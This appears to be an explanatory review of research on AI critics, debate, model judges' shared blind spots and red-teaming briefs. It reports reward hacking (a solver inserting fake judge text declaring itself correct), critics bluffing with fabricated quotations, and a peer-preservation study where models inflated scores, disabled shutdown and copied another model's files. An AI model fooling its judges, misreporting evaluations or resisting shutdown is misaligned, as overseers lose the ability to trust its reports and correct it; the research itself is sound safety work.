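*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports another finding by Saunders and colleagues, that larger models criticise better but also write answers that are harder to criticise.

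OpenAI tried to measure the gap between what CriticGPT could report and what it did report. In the tenth of cases where its best discriminator was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. If a critic can find bugs that the discriminator misses, the discriminator's score is not a reliable upper limit on what the critic could have reported. McAleese and colleagues left the question open.

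### Rewards for better answers and for correct verdicts

A developer can have the solver, the model that wrote the answer, revise its work after reading a critique, and reward the critic if the revision is better. Nobody then has to grade the critique itself. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a similar approach to train a critic of computer code, using the results of running the programs as feedback. For work that no program can test, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) uses preferences between the revised answers. Both methods are meant to produce criticism that a solver can act on, and the second paper reports better critiques and better revisions across five tasks.

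In early experiments for *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the solver fixed and rewarded a small critic only when the revised answer was correct. The critic became too conservative and encouraged the solver to leave its answers unchanged.

Suppose, for example, that the solver gets 60 of 100 answers right. A critic that approves everything leaves 60 right. A second critic objects to 20 of the 40 wrong answers and 18 of the right ones. The solver repairs 10 of the wrong answers but spoils 12 of the right ones, which leaves 58 right. The second critic therefore earns less than the first, even though it caught half of the wrong answers and the first caught none. Its reward depends partly on how well the solver uses criticism, so it earned nothing for the 10 correct objections that didn't lead to a repair.

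Xi and colleagues respond by training the critic in two stages. They first reward it for correctly judging whether the answer is right, then add the reward for the revised answer while trying to preserve the critic's accuracy.

A reward for correct verdicts also has a flaw, since a critic can earn it by correctly judging an answer wrong while giving a false reason. If an answer has an error in its third step, the three rewards score four possible responses from the critic quite differently.

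| Critic's response | Approval of the critique | Better revised answer | Correct verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names the error, but the solver can't repair it | Paid if the reader follows the point | Unpaid | Paid |
| Rejects the answer for an invented reason | Paid if the reader believes it | Paid only if the solver happens to fix the error | Paid |
| Rejects the answer and supplies the right one, without naming the error | Depends on the reader | Paid | Paid |
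| Finds no fault | Paid if the reader missed the error too | Unpaid | Unpaid |

None of the columns shows a reward given only for naming the error. The verdict reward is the hardest to game on whether a flaw exists, but it needs an answer key and doesn't check the critic's explanation. The revision reward favours criticism that somebody can use, but a critic can also earn it by giving away the answer.

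*MADA-RL* (2026) tries to direct a critic towards the cases where it is most needed. Several models answer a question, then the critic reads their answers and gives its own. The critic's training signal includes twice the difference between its correctness (1 or 0) and the share of the models that were right. This term is 2 if the critic is right when all the models were wrong, 0 if it is right when they were all right, and −2 if it is wrong when they were all right.

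A right answer earns exactly 2 points more than a wrong one on every question, whatever the other models did, even though this reward appears to include a bonus for catching mistakes. In the textbook version of this kind of training, subtracting a number that the critic cannot influence makes learning less noisy without changing which behaviour the training favours. To make the critic work harder on questions that other models got wrong, a deployer would have to widen the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers on those questions.

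### Why winning should reward honesty

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed another source of reward. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so the models can't both gain by agreeing to overlook each other's errors.

Suppose a debater writes a legal memo that cites forty cases, one of them invented. The judge has no time to look up all forty and would be fooled without help. If an opponent names the invented case, the judge only has to search for that one, and the opponent wins when the judge can't find it. A debater that keeps losing this way gets more reward by citing real cases.

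The mathematical version is more ambitious. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a proof that, if both sides play optimally, a judge that can only do quick calculations can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, such as working out who wins certain board games on very large boards. Each side points to the part of the other's argument that it disputes, which narrows the dispute until the judge has to check only one small claim.

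This favours truth only if the opponent can find the flaw and the judge can recognise it when the opponent points it out. The judge must also reject false accusations, or debaters will be rewarded for accusing honest opponents too. Finally, training has to bring both models close to their best play.

That last condition is harder to state than it sounds. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) examines what follows if each debater does as well as it can in the worst case. The responder's worst case is a proposer who is always right and whose arguments no reply can shake. The responder then loses every round no matter what it says, so by this standard a responder that can find every flaw is no better than one that finds none.

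### Arguments nobody can untangle

Beth Barnes described a more damaging problem in 2020, called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater presents a hundred-step proof with one wrong step, and finding that step would take more work than either side can do. The opponent may be certain that the conclusion is false but unable to say where the proof fails. If the rules require the opponent to attack one step, it will almost always attack a sound one and lose, so a debater trained to win would learn to write such proofs.

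Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in 2025 with a protocol called prover-estimator debate. As Guan and Hou (2026) describe it in *When Debate Fails*, the prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator, acting as the critic, gives each one a probability of being true without having to name a flaw. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it considers most mistaken and breaks that claim down. This continues until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check, and the prover gains if the estimator's probabilities were inaccurate.

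In the hundred-step proof, an estimator with no information about where the error is can give every step a 99% chance of being true. Each estimate is fair, and a prover that also can't locate the error has almost nothing to gain by disputing any of them. The critic is therefore rewarded for reporting its uncertainty accurately.

The guarantee assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its steps cannot change the conclusion much. A proof that needs all of its hundred steps is not stable. If the steps are independent and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that they all hold is about 37%. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an honest prover whose only argument is long and fragile, even if the argument is correct. The guarantee also assumes that the claim can be broken down into checkable pieces within a reasonable number of levels, and that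 the estimator plays its best response to the prover's strategy.

Guan and Hou trained models to play this game and report that the training consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models learned strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. They conclude that training can't necessarily reach an equilibrium that is good in theory, and that lack of scale doesn't fully explain the failure.

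The experiment can't establish the second point. Both players started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, and had to argue about passages thousands of words long. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The result shows that well-designed incentives don't guarantee good play by a weak learner, but it is little evidence of how a strong model would do. Theorists are still working on the problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes prover-estimator debate as progress and proposes another protocol.

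### Does debate help the judge?

Early experiments tested the simpler question of whether a judge gets more answers right after reading a debate. In 2024 Khan and colleagues had models argue about a text that the judge could not see. The debates helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But Elasky and colleagues point out that the benefit shrinks when the judge can also read the text, so some of it must have come from debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked rather than from exposing bad reasoning.

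Kenton and colleagues (2024) removed that advantage in much of their study by letting the judge see everything the debaters saw. They had weak models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer with no opponent, and with the judge answering alone. Debate did better than consultancy, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat the judge answering alone.

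Consultancy is also a rather weak baseline. Researchers often assign the consultant its answer at random, so it argues for falsehoods about half the time. According to a talk on the field, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in one earlier study accepted the consultant's answer around 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a better-calibrated judge and trained debaters to win. This training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants to persuade produced no such gain.

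Results with human judges have been more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after reading the models' arguments. Their accuracy rose by 6.9% when two models debated and fell by 1.3% when a single model acted as a consultant.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, deliberately including many who held false beliefs about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. In the main experiment, the share of correct judgements rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a lone consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

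The gain is real, but the final accuracy is modest, since guessing between the two statements would be right half the time. The consultant's readers also started ten points higher, so they had fewer mistakes to correct. Groups of judges did better than individuals. With weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Weaker AI judges gained less reliably. Without a prompt to adopt a belief first, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though a drop of that size could be chance. AI judges matter most for training, because developers need far more verdicts than people can supply.

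Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed record. They tested five pairs of a stronger model and a weaker judge on programming problems and visual puzzles. Their critic could agree with the answer or dispute it. In three pairs, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. The judge approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more right ones. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

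In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and once the critic had spoken, the judge did much less checking and tended to summarise the objection as though it were testimony. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but both conditions, the critic's advantage and the judge's checking, can be measured before anyone relies on a critic. They also found that later rounds of rebuttal added nothing to a single independent critique.

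### What a critic learns from trying to win

The critics in that study weren't trained to win, so they don't show how the reward affects a critic. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both solver and critic on difficult mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results, not to set the rewards.

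Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting text, written as if by the judge, that declared the solution correct. By 30% of the way through training, it did something like this in about 90% of its answers. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Researchers call exploiting errors in the judge's scoring to get more reward "reward hacking".

With a critic in the game, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a solver trained directly on the answer key. The gain at the peak is small, but accuracy then held steady, which matters more because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

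The critic turned out less well. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. Some of its objections pointed to steps that the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles about the problem's wording, such as whether a number might be complex, and these seldom won a majority of the votes.

The reward explains why the critic stopped conceding. If the solution is right and the critic concedes, the judge will almost certainly vote for the solver, and the critic gets close to nothing. If a baseless objection wins even one vote in ten, the critic earns 0.1. The game has no separate penalty for a false alarm, so any chance of fooling the judge makes objecting the better choice.

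The critic's instructions made no lasting difference to its behavior. The default prompt told it to be an "honest broker", confirming correct solutions and raising only material flaws. Another told it to make the strongest case against the solution. Kenton and colleagues saw the same adversarial nitpicking from the trained critic with either prompt.

The critic also had a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, its critiques kept getting longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer critiques. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless the designers restrict the players.

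They then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic now relied mostly on bluffs. It fabricated quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and used bold type and capital letters. These tactics easily swayed the judge. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level that the stronger judge achieved without a reply, although the solver's replies also became more heated.

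### A dishonest critic can still train an honest solver

The solver could improve while its critic was learning to bluff because its training depends on the difference between its rewards for right and wrong answers. Suppose a bluffing critic persuades the judge to reject 40% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. The judge's verdict on any single answer is then unreliable, but it still accepts right answers three times as often as wrong ones. In one run with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The critic invented errors throughout training and the judge believed them, but the solver's accuracy rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. Wells and colleagues (2026), in a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe, also found that the solver became more accurate while the critic exploited the judge with spurious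 objections.

This may be acceptable to a developer who only wants a better solver, but not to anyone who reads the critiques to learn what is wrong with a system, because the same training can produce a critic that makes up some of what it reports.

Rewards from CriticGPT's contractors and from debate judges share a weakness, because both depend on what someone believes, and that person can be tricked. In a debate, an opponent should help by exposing tricks. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how well this protects human judges. They had models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a common bias and left the other side's unchanged. Different versions relied on jargon, length, logical fallacies or information that the judge had read early.

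Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit, earning a small bonus if they were right. The rewriting shifted their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues applied the tricks to both true and false accusations, so the shift did not depend on who was guilty.

The sample was too small to show which of the tricks worked. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so typical rhetoric would probably have less effect. The opponents' speeches came from the original debates and so didn't respond to the tricks. A live opponent might have weakened the effect. Reinforcement learning could equally have strengthened it, because it reinforces whatever wins and so would search for the tricks that work best on a particular judge.

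Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tried rewarding the critic for correct verdicts, using an answer key and keeping the solver's answers fixed. When the reward depended on the critic's own verdict, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately. When the reward depended on bringing the judge to the right verdict, which included defending sound solutions, the critic improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict, or its votes too noisy, for the critic to learn much from them. The model could recognise a flawed solution, but convincing a weaker judge was a separate and harder task. Both versions needed an answer key, which a developer doesn't have for the work that most needs a critic.

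## Do model critics share the blind spots of the models they check?

Without an answer key, a model critic has little to judge by except what it learned in training. Nobody pays it, but it may come from the same company as the system it checks, have learned from much the same text, or even be a second copy of the same network. Suppose a chatbot wrongly writes that a drug is safe in pregnancy, and the critic approves the answer. The critic could have done so for three different reasons.

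A critic may wrongly approve another model's answer for three reasons. In self-preference, the critic scores the answer highly because it resembles what the critic itself would write. In correlated error, the critic has learned the same falsehood as the other model, so it would pass the claim no matter who made it. In leniency, the critic would have condemned the answer in an ordinary test but softens its report because a bad one would harm the other model. A deployer needs to know which of these is happening, because the remedies differ. Hiding which model wrote the answer, for example, may reduce leniency but does nothing about a shared falsehood.

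### What a second critic adds

Suppose two critics each miss a share m of the real flaws. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if one critic's misses are unrelated to the other's and 1 if both overlook exactly the same flaws. The share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m).

The first term is the share they would both miss if their errors were independent, and the second is the addition due to correlation. If each critic misses 20% of flaws, together they miss 4% when r is 0, 12% when it is 0.5 and 20% when it is 1. Put another way, the first critic leaves 20 of every 100 flaws behind. The second then finds 16 of those, or 8, or none at all. (This assumes that neither critic skips answers in the hope that the other will read them.)

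A second critic that misses more flaws can therefore be more useful if its misses are independent of the first's. If the first critic misses 20% of flaws, adding an independent one that misses 40% reduces the share that both miss to 8%, while adding one that misses 20% with a correlation of 0.5 reduces it to 12%. Independence can also increase false alarms. If each critic wrongly objects to 5% of sound answers and the deployer acts on either objection, two independent critics wrongly flag almost 10% of sound answers, compared with 5% for two identical ones.

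For a panel that votes, there is a similar formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish. A panel of k judges is worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. At a correlation of 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8 votes, and no number of judges is worth more than 2.

### How alike are models' mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, such pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

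This matters when a critic checks an answer by working out its own. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 questions wrong and the critic would get 50 of those wrong too. If the critic picked its wrong answers at random from three wrong options, it would match the chatbot on about 17 questions and pass those answers as correct. At the 60% rate, it would pass 30.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but only by 2.2 percentage points in the first collection and 6.6 in the second. When two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rate was 13.5 points higher in the first collection and about 5 points higher in the second. A company's name can be a poor guide to how a model was made. A Google model and one from the software firm Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly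 stated connection between them.

The researchers then used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key for the other models. They marked an answer right if it matched the judge's, even if both were wrong, and wrong if it didn't, even if it was correct. The judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company, and underrated stronger ones. No judge saw another model's work, because the researchers only compared the two sets of answers, so shared mistakes alone can produce what looks like favouritism.

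Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had judges actually read the answers. They began by measuring how similar each judge was to each of 39 models, using a score called CAPA:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models of that accuracy would agree if they were otherwise unrelated. For example, two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on about 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is about 0.42. The full version of CAPA also accounts for how confident each model was in each option.

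Goel and colleagues then removed the options from 8,707 questions, had the models answer in their own words, and asked nine judges to mark each answer right or wrong from their own knowledge. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84 across the nine judges, and ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for the models' accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% versus 41%).

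Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", after research on recruiters who favour applicants like themselves. The experiment can't distinguish the preference this name suggests from shared ignorance, since a judge that shares the answerer's misconceptions will mark the resulting mistakes as correct. Goel and colleagues also say they found a correlation, not a cause.

Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. This is more worrying than their other result for anyone who hopes that better models will make better critics. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency. Both studies used models that are now old, and multiple-choice questions are an imperfect stand-in for criticism. A critic that can run a program or look up a source also relies less on memory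 than these judges did.

A more recent paper, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), tested nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer was correct if it matched what most of 100 human readers had said. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. If two critics each missed 20% of flaws and their errors were equally correlated, about 10% of all flaws would get past both.

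The nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes by Kish's formula. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than it appeared. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

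Some of these "errors" are open to dispute. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, and the models may share a stricter idea of contradiction than the human majority. In about half of the mistakes on pairs that every judge got wrong, the judge wrongly saw a contradiction. But the panel was worth only about two votes on a separate test of choosing the better of two responses, so a different definition of contradiction can't fully explain the judges' shared errors.

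*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, a somewhat higher figure. Changing the model family, prompt style or random starting point of training did not eliminate the shared errors.

### Do models prefer their own answers?

Much of the interest in self-preference goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and one by another model or a person. The models chose their own more often than an even-handed judge would. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models' self-preference grew roughly in step with that ability.

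The researchers also labelled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary carried their own name. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other set or with Llama 2. Recognition may well contribute to self-preference, but these results don't prove it. The judges' choices were also inconsistent, and Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the same two summaries were shown in reverse order.

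A model may prefer its own answer because it is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) criticises earlier studies for using the same pool of models as judges and as competitors, so each judge faced a different set of competitors.

A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a right one may not be favouring itself, because a model that couldn't answer a question is likely to judge other answers to it poorly. To separate the two explanations, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions that the judge had got wrong and measured how often it preferred its own wrong answer to a better one. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and measured again. Only the difference counts as self-preference, because the question is just as hard both times.

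With this control applied to the methods of four earlier studies, the judge's uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. In one reading-comprehension test, a small Llama model had seemed to favour its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but it favoured other models' wrong answers more often.

After Roytburg and colleagues applied the control, the remaining self-preference was larger in more capable judges, at least in the Qwen 2.5 series. On a set of everyday requests, the three smallest models showed none, while the excess was 4.9 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.2 for the 14-billion and 11.9 for the 32-billion. Uncertainty explains less of a better judge's choices, and a better judge may also have a more consistent style of its own to prefer. However, the researchers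 used three other models to determine which answers were inferior, so some of the excess could be disagreement about quality.

A deployer is more likely to use a related model as a critic than an identical copy. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). No model judged its own text. Each family's judge compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts.

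Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor their own model family by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. In all four cases, answers did better with a judge from their own family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. Measuring how much more often a judge chooses its own family than the others confuses bias with answer quality. By that measure, the Qwen judge looked heavily biased and the Yi judge hardly at all, but only because Qwen's answers were good and Yi's were weak. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) similarly controls for quality in medical answers, comparing the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with its average rank from outside judges.

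Familiar wording may explain much of the family effect. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of a text, and text from the judges' own family was about twice as predictable to them per piece as text from other families. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that predictability causes the rest of the pattern. There are also signs of family preference among judges of material that combines images and text. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), nine of twelve pairings between different Qwen-based models leaned in the related model's favour.

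A self-preference of a few percentage points can decide a contest between two similar products. But correlated errors seem more dangerous when a critic has to judge whether a particular answer is wrong. A critic that mildly prefers its own style can still notice an invented court case, unless it has learned the same falsehood. Sensitivity to answer order was also a worse failing than self-preference in Awuni and colleagues' panel, whose judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the order changed.

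### Softening a bad report

Testing leniency requires a critic that can detect bad work and has information about the consequences of its verdict. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, built such situations for eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), the setting was a fictional company called OpenBrain, where an honest evaluation would lead to another model being shut down.

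In one task, the critic scored 20 answers by the other model against a benchmark. The researchers had made sure that the answers deserved to fail, and a failing score meant the other model would be shut down. In another task, the critic graded a year of financial results that showed steady losses and deserved a C under the company's guidelines. The critic could also see a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10, based on how well it had worked with the other model in the past. Nobody told critics to protect the other model, but they sometimes raised a poor performer's score enough to keep it above the threshold.

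The published summary gives rates of up to 99%, but that range also covers behaviours such as disabling the shutdown system and copying the other model's files, so it is not the rate at which critics inflated scores.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, found an effect in the same direction in most scenarios. Critics' evaluations were biased towards the other model even after a bad working relationship, and more so after a good one. The size of the effect is much less certain. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter's team reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged setup, their results also differed from the ones they had published.

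The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. Across the four models tested, the critics were about as lenient to the person as to the AI, which counts against the idea that AI systems are loyal to each other. A simpler explanation is that models have learned to go easy on anyone who would suffer from a bad report, both from human writing and from training to be considerate, but the experiment didn't test for a cause.

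Some Claude models openly refused to do the evaluation because they considered the shutdown unethical. A refusal does less damage than a false score because the deployer knows the evaluation wasn't done.

If stakes and past relations make critics lenient, the obvious precaution is to show the critic only the work. This is easy when the critic reads single answers but harder when it searches through a company's files. In one version of the experiment, the critics learned of the relationship from such a file. Models might also coordinate to pass each other's bad work, in which case a panel of critics would not catch it, however different their errors were.

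### Mixing providers and dividing the work

Companies that build multi-model systems often use one provider's model as the writer and another's as the critic. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe one such commercial system in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*. Their company, Isotopes AI, built it for financial analysis. One critic checks the code the system writes, a second checks its charts, and a third compares the finished output with the user's request.

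In 130 of the 522 user sessions they analysed, the first attempt passed every critic. The other 392 needed at least one correction or ended with the user rejecting the result. The code critic accounted for 337 of these (86.0%), the chart critic for 7 (1.8%) and the output critic for another 7. Users rejected the result in the remaining 41.

The gap between 86.0% and 1.8% shows only that the critics have different jobs, though Vijayaraghavan and colleagues regard it as evidence that they fail in different ways. Both percentages are shares of the same 392 sessions, so they mostly reflect how often each kind of problem came up. We can't tell from them whether the chart critic caught every faulty chart or one in ten. To measure independence, researchers would need to have both critics check for the same flaws and count how often both missed the same ones.

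The paper also multiplies the failure rates of the three successive stages to get 7.8%, and presents this as matching the 7.9% of sessions that users rejected. The two figures must agree, because the rates are 392 out of 522, 48 out of 392 and 41 out of 48, and their product is 41 out of 522, which is the rejection rate itself. They would match however strongly the critics' errors were correlated.

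The 392 sessions aren't a count of real errors either. If a critic wrongly rejected sound code and then accepted the next version, the session counted as a successful catch. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false alarms. They also count a session as a success if the user didn't reject it, although users can overlook mistakes too.

In a smaller test, the full system solved one accounting task in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for a single model. Asking the single model to check its own work made things worse, because it abandoned a correct answer in 3 of 5 attempts. This suggests that some outside check is useful. But the full system also plans, runs code and retries, and the test didn't include a version that used one provider for every role, so it doesn't show how much the mix of providers contributed.

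Dividing the work can still be sensible, because a chart specialist may find flaws that a code critic never looks for. But the chart specialist doesn't provide a second opinion on the code, and none of the specialists will catch a misunderstanding they all share.

The evidence for mixing providers is modest. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company make more similar errors, so changing company should help a little, but Kohli's seven model families still amounted to only about two independent votes. A deployer would do better to test possible critics on known flaws and choose a pair that misses different ones. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between two judges ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. If two critics each miss 20% of flaws, both would miss the same flaw about 7% of the time at the lowest correlation and about 14% at the highest.

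A deployer that wants high scores more than useful criticism could use the same measurements to choose a judge that resembles its own model. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this choice alone would be enough to raise the model's score, and nobody reading the final score would notice.

A critic from another company might be unfair to the deployer, since that company may gain if the deployer looks bad. The critic itself has no share in anyone's sales, so a rival's interest could affect its verdicts only through how the rival trained or instructed it. Awuni and colleagues' family effect is the closest evidence, but it doesn't settle the question. Their judges had to divide a fixed amount of support between two answers, so favouring one family would produce the same numbers as being harsh towards the other. In a direct comparison between the two companies' products, the deployer loses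 a few points either way. But if the critic is judging only the deployer's answers, the result doesn't show that a rival's model would be unfair.

The deployer can check for this by having several other companies' models review the same answers. A rival's model that objects much more often than the rest may be biased, or it may be the only one without the others' blind spot. Someone has to examine the disputed answers to find out which.

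## How much do instructions decide what a red team finds?

A red team works from a brief that sets out what to attack, what counts as a harmful result, what is off limits and how long to spend. Two equally skilled teams can find different flaws because their briefs differ.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tried to measure how much the brief matters. They first compared the instructions in 228 published works on AI red-teaming, 38 in which people did the attacking and 190 in which software did. The instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Six concern the text itself:

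- how narrow a subject it names
- how long it is
- whether it gives examples
- whether it defines harm
- what it permits and forbids
- what format it requires for the results

The other seven concern the exercise around it: who takes part, which system they attack and through what interface, what role they play, how the organisers judge success, the limits on time and attempts, whether everyone works at once, and the incentives.

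Red-team instructions vary widely. Anthropic asked paid crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and left most other choices to them, while other exercises name a single field, such as medicine, or list several categories of harm with criteria for each. Some give people thirty minutes and others two weeks. Human red-teamers are often told what they must not do, whereas models used as attackers are commonly told that no legal or ethical limits apply. Two exercises that supposedly test the same system for the same harm may therefore have almost nothing in common. Readers often can't check, because some reports withhold the instructions to prevent misuse and others mention red-teaming without describing the instructions.

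### An experiment with 45 briefs

Feffer and colleagues then ran a simulation in which only the brief changed. They started with five real briefs, from exercises by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A model rewrote each one for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, to their bodies or property, and to their mental health) at three levels of precision, which produced 45 briefs. For physical harm, the broadest version named only "physical harm", the next named loss of life, and the most precise added an example, a request for instructions to make the poison ricin.

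A small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set, and the researchers tried every attack on five target models with public weights. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave a usable result.

| Feature of the brief | Share of attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| With examples of harm | 21.7% |
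| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm | 15.1% |
| Without definitions | 18.7% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| Broad risk | 18.3% |
| Narrower risk | 16.1% |
| One specific harm | 17.3% |

Examples and definitions have opposite effects, though both make a vague request more concrete. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a definition sets a boundary and may prompt refusals. They also suggest that a short brief leaves the attacker free to use what it already knows, a long one supplies useful context, and a medium one restricts the attacker without helping it much. The experiment didn't test these explanations.

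The average figures for precision combine quite different patterns. For autonomy and physical harm, success fell each time the brief became more precise. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. This rise accounts for the whole rebound in the average.

The subject also changed as the briefs became more precise. The broad autonomy brief was about people's ability to make their own decisions, but the most precise one was about getting a model to reproduce a long passage from a copyrighted novel. A lower success rate therefore doesn't establish that precision makes a red team less effective, since the targets might just be better protected against that request.

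### Is the brief as important as the model?

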